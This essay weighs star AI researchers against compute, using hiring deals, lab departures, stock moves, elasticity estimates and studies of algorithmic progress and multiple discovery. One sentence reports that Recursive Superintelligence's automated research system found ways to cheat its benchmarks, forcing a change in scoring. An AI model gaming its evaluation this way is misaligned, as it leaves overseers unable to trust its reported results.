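Adept had worked on agents that operate ordinary software before its co-founders joined Amazon in June 2024. Its former chief executive, David Luan, set up an Amazon laboratory in San Francisco that released a web-browsing agent, Nova Act, in March 2025. Amazon's own models have stayed behind the leaders. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Ergo, a downloadable model Amazon had just released, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Nothing public connects Ergo to the Adept deal.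 Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic's models do well.

Neither company took the lead by buying a team, but neither spent nearly as much on individual researchers as Meta did, or needed to be first as badly as a company that sells only AI.

### Companies built around famous scientists

Investors have backed famous founders long before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. As planned, it had released nothing. Sutskever had said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A scientist who can raise that much on reputation alone has a good alternative to any job, which helps explain the pay Meta had to offer.

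Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025, and by October it had a product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt other companies' open models. But it has had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that month. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, went back to OpenAI in early 2026 after Thinking Machines dismissed him, for reasons he disputes. Luke Metz left too. Kahn notes that Zoph ran enterprise sales at OpenAI and had left again by June. Within about a year, much of the group that investors had backed was working elsewhere.

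Several of the older star-founded companies, including Character.AI, Adept and Inflection, ended as acqui-hires. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a similar deal in June 2026 for the team behind Essential AI, whose best-known researcher, Ashish Vaswani, also co-wrote the Transformer paper. These deals can benefit founders, but they mean that few of the companies ever showed what their stars could build with a frontier lab's resources.

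Anthropic is the great exception among companies founded by star researchers. Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, after several of them had worked on GPT-3. They moved as a team that already knew how to train large models, and stock analysts who moved in teams also kept up their performance. Anthropic now has the highest-scoring model. Its success shows that star-founded companies don't all fail, despite the acqui-hires, but because it is an exception, it would be wrong to value the next one as if it were Anthropic.

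Most of the newest founders come from Google. David Silver, one of the best-known experts on reinforcement learning, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Yann LeCun raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for the company he founded after leaving Meta. In August, Dean and Vinyals founded Discovery Loop with two other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company is freer to make decisions that are not purely financial.

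刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, describes Discovery Loop's plan to have AI models help propose experiments, run many of them at once, analyse the results and choose what to try next. The company will first use this loop to improve its own machine learning methods, and later apply it to chips, drugs and materials. Dean said that focus was one advantage of a small company, and that a small, well-funded team can now rent computing power that only giant companies used to have. Le admitted that current models are not yet good at proposing new ideas worth trying, so people will supply some of them at first.

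Discovery Loop is only a few months old, but another company, Recursive Superintelligence, has published results from a similar loop. Kahn reports that the system set records on three tests that involved improving small AI systems on a fixed budget. In one, it cut the running time of low-level chip programs by 18% across 235 tasks. It also found ways to cheat, so its makers had to change how they scored it. These tests have clear goals and quick answers, which makes them much easier than deciding what a frontier lab should work on next.

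### Labs that lost their stars

OpenAI has lost more famous researchers than any other lab but has rarely been far from first place. Sutskever, Murati and Zoph all left in 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September that year, the same month Murati and Zoph resigned. At least ten more people went to Meta in the summer of 2025, yet by January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index.

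Some of these models were well under way before the departures, and OpenAI might have done better if everyone had stayed. Its trouble with pretraining could have been a delayed effect of losing people, though no public account shows this. But the record shows that a large, rich lab can lose its best-known researchers without collapsing. OpenAI could replace them because good people wanted to work there, an advantage that German university departments lost along with their stars.

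Apple seems to have fared worst after losing a star, but its AI work was probably already weak. Ruoming Pang, who ran its AI models team, left for Meta in July 2025, and six months later Apple announced that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. But Bloomberg had reported a week before Pang left that Apple was considering outside models, so he may have left because Apple had lost confidence in its own work.

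Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. But the head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that xAI's models ranked above Google's best released model that August. Elon Musk's enormous data centres are one obvious possible reason xAI kept up.

Google's losses were the most varied. Shazeer joined OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture, according to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). Moyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* that Sam Altman welcomed him as someone he had wanted to work with for ten years. Jumper left for Anthropic two days later. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold, also went there, which makes his departure closer to a team move.

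Besides working on proteins, Jumper was a core member of Google's AI coding effort, according to 听雨, citing Bloomberg. Anthropic already led in coding and wanted to do more biology, so it could use his experience in both.

Neither man has explained his move. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were poaching aggressively, being behind was frustrating, and anyone who joined OpenAI or Anthropic before its stock market listing might become very rich. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that money was Jumper's main reason and suspects he thought the science would be better at Anthropic. That would be worse for Google, because it can raise pay more easily than it can become the best place to do research.

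Google tried to keep researchers by giving some large retention bonuses and others special stock that vested unusually fast. But some complaints had little to do with pay. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 employees signed a letter against a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several people publicly said they resigned because of the deal.

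Dean's exit probably hurt Google less than Shazeer's. Google owns part of Discovery Loop and will earn money by selling it computing power, and the founders plan to keep working with Google on machine learning systems. Google gets none of these benefits when a researcher joins OpenAI.

### What Alphabet's share price measured

On Monday 22 June 2026, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 7%, according to Quartz (2026). Thairath Online's *Google Parent Alphabet Shares Plunge Most in a Year* (2026) reports that they closed about 5% down, the steepest one-day fall in over a year. That fall reduced Alphabet's market value by more than $200 billion, over seventy times what Google had paid to get Shazeer back.

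The wider market was also weak that day, though Alphabet did worse than the Nasdaq index and other big technology companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in a weekend interview that AI models were becoming interchangeable. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) also mentions worries about Alphabet's spending and a California court's refusal to grant Google a new trial over claims that YouTube is addictive.

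Rallies' *Alphabet plunges 6.8% after two top AI researchers depart and SpaceX slumps* points to SpaceX, whose shares fell 10% that day. Alphabet owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, but that stake can explain only a little of Alphabet's fall. A Fortune headline that week put SpaceX's loss at $400 billion. Even if all of that loss came on the Monday, Alphabet's stake would have lost about $20 billion, a tenth of Alphabet's own fall.

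The timing suggests that investors were reacting to more than the loss of two researchers. Shazeer's move was public before American markets opened on Thursday 18 June. Jumper's news came on the Friday, when markets were closed for a holiday. By Monday investors had had a full day to trade on Shazeer's departure, and only Jumper's was new. If the fall measured the researchers' value, most of it would have to be attributed to Jumper, who had never led Gemini.

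More likely, the second departure changed how investors interpreted the first. One resignation can be personal, but two within days suggested that people who knew Google's unreleased models did not expect it to win. An analyst quoted by Quartz said the moves raised "the concern that Google is losing the war for talent". Investors could value that information about the whole lab at $200 billion even if neither man's future work was worth a hundredth of that.

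The market could also be wrong. Gemini's use and adoption had not visibly stalled in June, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell another 4% in August, when Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and Dean left. *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers) argued that the news meant little, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over, had in practice already been running the laboratory. Gemini 4's score in November suggests that the gloomier investors overreacted.

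### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic has kept its people better than its rivals have. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

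These figures make Anthropic look slightly better than it should. It was small two years earlier, so the 80% covers only a few early recruits who had chosen an unusual company. A fast-growing lab also hires more people from each rival than it loses to them. And DeepMind's figure was within 2 points of Anthropic's, which did not protect it from what happened in 2026.

Amodei said on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate pay within it. The company refused to break this rule to match Meta's offers. Amodei thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick that person. The policy also keeps one enormous offer from pushing up everyone else's pay.

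Anthropic is still an expensive employer. Its average employee now costs nearly $1.3 million a year, and staff who joined before a planned stock market listing may gain far more than that. Meta paid a great deal to a few people, while Anthropic pays a lot to nearly everybody and relies on the value of its stock for the rest. This works only while the company is succeeding. A lab whose stock nobody expects to rise would have to offer something else, and Meta offered money up front.

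DeepSeek is a better example of doing without stars. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston looked at who wrote five of its papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half of the roughly 200 researchers whose careers they could trace had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution.

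These were not ordinary recruits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he hires mostly new graduates and doctoral students from China's top universities, and values ability over experience. He seems to have done what Hassabis did with Jumper, on a larger scale. DeepSeek also had thousands of Nvidia chips from Liang's investment fund, and could learn from the published work of every Western lab.

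DeepSeek's researchers did original work as well as copying. They devised a way for a model to store the text it is working on in less memory, and a simpler form of reinforcement learning that many other labs adopted. Unknown people can evidently have useful new ideas, but a firm that wants to hire them must judge them without a reputation to go by. Most firms that pay for stars do so to avoid making that judgment.

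### How small an effect the rankings could show

These cases are too few and too different to show how much a star researcher is worth, but they do rule out some strong claims. OpenAI survived losing famous researchers. Microsoft and Amazon each bought a team but did not take the lead, while Anthropic reached first place without matching the biggest offers.

Comparing winners with losers would still mislead, because stars tend to join labs that are already doing well. Anthropic was ahead when Jumper arrived. If its next models are good, he may have helped, or he may have chosen the lab that was going to build them anyway. Meta's case is more informative than most because it was behind and still used money to persuade people to join. Differences in computing power also make the comparison misleading, because companies that can afford stars can also afford chips.

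Even a star who is worth a fortune would barely change a lab's ranking. Suppose a researcher makes a lab's research compute 5% more useful, which is worth $500 million a year on a $10 billion budget. A lab that increases its compute spending as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic have adds 5% in about two weeks, so the researcher moves its schedule forward by only that much. A gain of 30% would move it forward by two to three months.

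Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its deadlines by more than two weeks, and one revision of a test index can move a lab several places in the rankings. Outsiders who follow the rankings could therefore fail to notice that a lab has a researcher worth $500 million a year, or conclude that it has one when it doesn't. The labs can judge this better because they can measure how much computing power each new training recipe saves, as Meta did for Muse Spark, and they know who proposed each change.

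## Whether researchers or computing power limit AI research

Matt Deitke's contract averages $62.5 million a year, enough to rent about 3,600 top-end Nvidia chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000 such chips, so neither hiring him nor renting the chips would transform a large lab. Which would help more depends partly on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and whether more chips can make up for a shortage of researchers.

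### How far one can replace the other

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. For AI research, with L for researchers and K for research compute, a common choice is:

research output = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers count relative to chips. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is high, a lab short of chips can largely make up for it with people, who might plan experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If it is near zero, people and chips work like drivers and lorries, where a haulage firm with ten of each gains nothing from an eleventh driver. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

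Suppose that a is 0.5 and that L and K both start at 1. If the lab hires more researchers without buying more chips, its output grows to the following multiples of its starting level:

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
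| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the rows look similar until the number of researchers becomes very large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an elasticity of 0.83 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. The elasticity matters little for a single hire. Even at 0.1, a lab that starts in balance gets about 0.5% more research from 1% more researchers. A star hire adds nothing only if the lab already has more researchers than its chips can support.

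### How labs split their research budgets

A lab that minimises its costs will shift money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's share of spending then measures how much research output depends on it. If researchers account for a third of the research budget, hiring 1% more of them should raise output by a third of 1%.

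In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier labs, with two-thirds as their central figure. This fits the audited accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, where compute is 75% and 72% of combined spending on staff and research compute, if all staff are treated as researchers. The equal weights in the table therefore give researchers too much weight. If researchers have a weight of one third, doubling their number at an elasticity of 2.58 adds 30% instead of 47%.

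These shares also give a rough estimate of what a star is worth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projects that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. If the share for people is half the share for chips, a hire who adds 1% to the lab's effective research workforce is worth as much as 0.5% more chips, or about $45 million a year. Somebody paid at Deitke's rate would have to add about 1.4% to justify the pay.

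However, budgets show only what managers believe. If a lab's managers wrongly think that chips matter most, they will buy too many, and the high spending on chips will look like evidence that chips matter most.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what labs actually bought. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. If a lab minimises its costs, then:

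ln(K/L) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data. The estimate is 2.58, so when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.58% more compute per person. This estimate suggests that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

However, a training run that was close to the frontier in 2016 was tiny by the standards of 2024. If researchers learn mainly from tests near full size, they need a certain number of those tests, and each test takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 with this version.

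A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, because it would mean that labs used relatively less of whatever had become relatively cheaper. But the estimate is imprecise: the wider of Whitfill and Wu's two standard errors implies a range from about −0.9 to 0.7, so they interpret the result as an elasticity close to zero. If they are right, doubling the number of researchers while the number of large experiments stays fixed adds hardly anything, whereas the estimate based on raw compute implies a gain of 47%.

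The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs bought much more compute per person as its price fell, which looks like substitution. But they didn't replace experiments with more hiring as experiments became more expensive, which makes experiments and researchers look like complements.

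The near-zero estimate may also depend heavily on an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments. The true ratio may well differ from a third, since Epoch AI estimates that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. That wouldn't matter much if the ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on experiments could be "badly wrong".

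The high estimate also depends heavily on the data and method. It fell to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards were used, and to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, but a star's value to a lab depends heavily on how the star contributes. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and hires a star who does as much work as 100 of them. With equal weights, that adds about 5% to research output if the elasticity is 2.58, and nothing if it is zero and experiments are scarce. If the star instead chooses better experiments, so that everybody learns 10% more from each one, the effect is the same as running 10% more experiments. That also adds about 5% at an elasticity of 2.58, but it adds the full 10%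 if the elasticity is zero and experiments are scarce.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes this skill as a multiplier for how well a lab can predict the results of big runs from small ones. A lab that can trust tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu hold the multiplier fixed, but a researcher who could let a lab trust tests ten times smaller would be worth a tenfold increase in its research compute. So if compute is the bottleneck, a lab has little reason to hire more typical researchers but a very good reason to pay for research taste.

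### Later models, and the experiments nobody has run

Later research has mostly explored what different elasticities would imply, without establishing which is correct. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how halving the growth rate of compute would affect the length of task that AI systems can complete. If compute were the only input to research, growth in task length would also halve. If human researchers contributed too, and their number kept growing at its old rate, growth in task length would still fall by about 45%. The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, at which more hiring would make up for very little of a shortage of chips.

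Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the usual formula, which adds researchers together. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, some of which only the more capable can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 taken from an earlier model of AI automation, so the hardest tasks limit overall progress. That would justify paying a great deal for someone who can do them. But Tadepalli assumes this structure without testing it and leaves out the compute that experiments need. The model is mainly about AI systems doing research, and in 49% of its simulations they set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

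Cunningham and his co-authors, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings on substitution inconclusive. They suggest three ways to get a better answer:

- A lab could give its teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, and compare their progress. This would be the best evidence, but it is expensive.
- It could do the same with AI labour in place of human labour, which would cost less.
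- It could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. This would be the cheapest.

Asking managers about doubling both inputs separates two problems. If they expect 5% more output from doubling either people or chips and 100% more from doubling both, the two are strong complements. If they expect only 50% more from doubling both, large research efforts are wasteful in some other way. But doubling is a rather small change for estimating the elasticity. In the table above, doubling one input raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could guess well enough to tell those apart. A tenfold increase multiplies output by 1.8 and 4.6 respectively, which should be much easier to distinguish.

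Ho and Whitfill also want experiments with random compute budgets. They suggest separately checking whether progress comes mostly from labs with plenty of compute or "from the same set of researchers over and over". The second pattern would be hard to explain if only compute mattered. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the best researchers tend to work at labs with plenty of compute.

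### Where algorithmic progress came from

The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). One possible explanation is that thousands of researchers each found a small improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small models without some of the improvements and measuring how much more computing power they needed.

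Most individual changes saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gave an expected 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM, the type of network that many language models used before the Transformer, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A lab that pays bonuses based on the compute each researcher's idea saves on its own could pay for nearly three times the real gain.

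Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
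|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. The shares are calculated from logarithms because savings multiply. Ho and his colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a sevenfold saving, or 20% of all progress, because they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

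These results support both the case for star researchers and the case for chips. If one new design accounts for most of a decade's progress, whoever finds the next one could be worth almost any salary. But the Transformer became so valuable because companies kept building bigger models. For models trained with very little compute, all the decade's progress may amount to only about a 20-fold gain. The same idea is therefore worth much more to a rich lab, which can also outbid a poor one for the person likely to have it.

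A lab may also need large experiments to recognise a good idea. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas can help little at small scale but a lot at large scale, so a researcher with only a few chips might abandon one as important as the Transformer.

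The evidence has some large gaps. Gundlach's team extended its LSTM trend to more than 100,000 times the compute used in its experiments, and a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. The team's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better training data, which the team did not test, could explain some of the shortfall. Epoch AI thinks data may even account for most software progress, and points out that models improved a great deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

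If data also limits AI research, labs have a third option besides hiring stars and buying more computing power. They can pay for data, as Meta did when it hired doctors. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, although somebody still has to decide which data to collect.

Growth in computing power also makes researchers' contribution harder to estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and computing power grew together, so some of the progress that economists attribute to researchers may have happened only because computing power increased. If computing power stopped growing, the same researchers would probably achieve less.

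### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Most fields need more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine.

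The same thing seems to be happening in AI, only much faster. Ho and Whitfill estimate that after late 2022 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. With a two-thirds weight on compute, total research input roughly tripled each year. Methods became about three times as efficient each year, a rate they assume was steady. If it was, OpenAI had to triple its research input every year just to keep improving at the same rate. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that labs can make only once, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

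This limits what any single purchase can do. Suppose a star permanently makes all of a lab's research, including colleagues' work, 5% more productive. If efficiency rises in proportion to research input, as these figures suggest, the lab's methods end up about 5% better than they would have been, but that lead does not grow from year to year. The lab could get the same lead by buying about 7.5% more research chips, which would cost $750 million a year on a compute budget of $10 billion. A star who could do this would be cheap at $62.5 million, but very few people can make a whole lab 5% more productive.

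Large labs also waste effort when several people try the same thing. Economists call this stepping on toes, and usually model it by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from there to 200,000. Both powers are guesses. To get 10% more from its researchers, a lab of 4,000 would need about 580 more people at a power of 0.7 and nearly 1,500 at 0.3. At Anthropic's average pay, they would cost about $750 million a year in the first case and $1.9 billion in the second, even if the hiring did not push up wages.

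One very good person avoids much of this waste, because people don't duplicate their own work. Duplication is therefore a better argument for paying a star than for expanding the staff. It less clearly favours spending on chips over people, because two teams that run the same experiment waste chips as well as time. Whitfill and Wu apply the penalty to people and compute together for this reason.

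### A company with one week to work

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining three companies that use the same total amount of computing power, 10 million years of work by a single Nvidia H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of today's frontier labs | As mixed as at today's labs | All among the best in the world |

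Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. Greenblatt argues that if having much less labour slows research this much, having much more should speed it up a great deal. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp, which stands for a lab whose AI systems do the research, would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

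Whether the argument works depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, with equal weights, a lab that starts in balance and loses nine-tenths of its researchers does 5.5 times less research, while a lab that gets ten times as many does only 1.8 times more. At 2.58, the figures are 2.2 times less and 4.6 times more. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still be sceptical about AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a wheat farmer who would suffer badly with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

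They doubt that AI labs are in the farmer's position. Computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful, so today's mix of people and chips is probably not special. On the discussion site LessWrong, one reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* replied that the number of experiments near frontier scale had not grown in the same way. The reader also doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, because those models could not have learned to reason. The same disagreement lies behind Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and the thought experiment cannot resolve it.

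Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and that nobody today would know how to use that many. Labs have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had too few people would have automated far more of its work. This suggests that labs can substitute chips for people, or people for chips, more easily over several years than within one. A lab that suddenly gets many more chips may struggle to find people who can use them well, and may pay those people a lot until it adapts.

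Greenblatt and Lifland concede one difference that matters for hiring. SlowCorp has lost every researcher above the median, while AutomatedCorp has replaced everyone with the best. A few excellent researchers may matter a great deal, and a few thousand more might add much less, particularly if their main job is deciding what everyone else should try. If so, a lab with nobody who can make those decisions well should hire a star before it buys more machines. A lab that already has several stars would probably do better to spend its next $62.5 million on chips.

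## Whether conceptual advances wait for a few people

A researcher with good taste gets more out of a lab's chips. Several of the best-known people in AI go further and believe the field is now shorter of ideas than of chips.

### The case that ideas are scarce

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who runs Safe Superintelligence, said that AI had been through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Once researchers had a recipe that improved reliably with more data and computing power, he said, companies invested in it because the risk was low. Everyone then did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

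Sutskever thinks the age of research has returned, because the supply of text for pretraining is finite and he doubts that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything. He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model can practise on every known programming problem and still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but "something important" would still be missing.

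He also argues that computing power was the limit in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but their computers were too small for a convincing demonstration. He thinks it no longer limits the testing of ideas. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics chips, and by his account no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64.

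Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after people had tried it at larger and larger scales. He asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. But Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever has an obvious interest in believing that ideas matter more than chips, because investors are funding his company for its ideas.

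Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has much more computing power and also thinks something is missing. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience instead of only when a company trains a new model. He also wanted better memory. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds world models to the list and quotes him on hierarchical planning, or breaking a large goal into smaller ones.

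In June 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said on the *No Priors* podcast that a dozen or two very strong researchers could make real progress in AI, according to *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026). He was talking about Biohub, the medical research organisation he runs with his wife, Priscilla Chan. *Zuckerberg: a Dozen AI Researchers Can Drive Breakthroughs* reports that he also said in the interview that every lab probably feels short of computing power. He has given a larger figure for Meta's own lab, 50 to 100 people, according to *Mark Zuckerberg said there are very few 'seats on the boat'*.

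Zuckerberg may well be right about team size, but that doesn't make any particular small team irreplaceable. If a dozen good people can find the next important idea, and ten labs each have a dozen such people, then no single lab's team is essential to the field. Sutskever's argument has a similar gap, because a shortage of ideas could mean either that few people are able to have them or that nearly everyone who could has been busy scaling.

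### How often two people have the same idea

The opposing view is older than AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Critics attacked the list for being vague about what counted as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but the pattern was hard to dismiss.

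The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In AI, the tools would include computing power. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the boldest version of his claim, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton thought that when only one person is recorded as making a discovery, others would usually have made it later if they had not heard about it first, and the historian John Hedley Brooke describes these cases as forestalled multiples.

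Merton still thought genius mattered. He thought other people would eventually make all of a great scientist's discoveries again, but that it would take a considerable number of them. On that view, a firm that hires a genius gets the work of many good researchers, and the world gets the discoveries sooner.

A theory is very hard to refute if its supporters count duplicate discoveries as confirmation and explain away every discovery without a duplicate. The lists of duplicates also include only work that somebody finished. Merton admitted that historians usually don't know how many other people worked on a problem and failed. The management researcher Michaël Bikard says in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* that nobody observes the opportunities nobody takes, so researchers see the successes and miss the failures.

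Suppose that discoverers are spread at random across possible ideas, with an average of one per idea (a Poisson distribution). Then 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Someone who listed only the ideas with two or more discoverers would conclude that discovery is inevitable, although more than a third of possible ideas had gone undiscovered.

It is better to start with all the work in a field and count the duplicates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. When Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in 1966, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% for any one project. Structural biology has unusually good records, because researchers deposit their protein models confidentially before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records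 to show that about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

Bikard wanted to revive Ogburn and Thomas's project with a more precise method. He looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that they treat the two as one finding. He found only 10,927 pairs among about 29 million medical papers, but the method works only for papers that others have cited several times, so it too misses the people who gave up.

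These rates give a rough idea of how long the world would wait if the first discoverer had done something else. Clancy assumes that the chance of somebody else publishing the idea stays the same every year. On that assumption:

| Yearly chance that somebody else publishes it | Typical (median) wait | Chance that nobody does within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% |
| 3% | 23 years | 54% |
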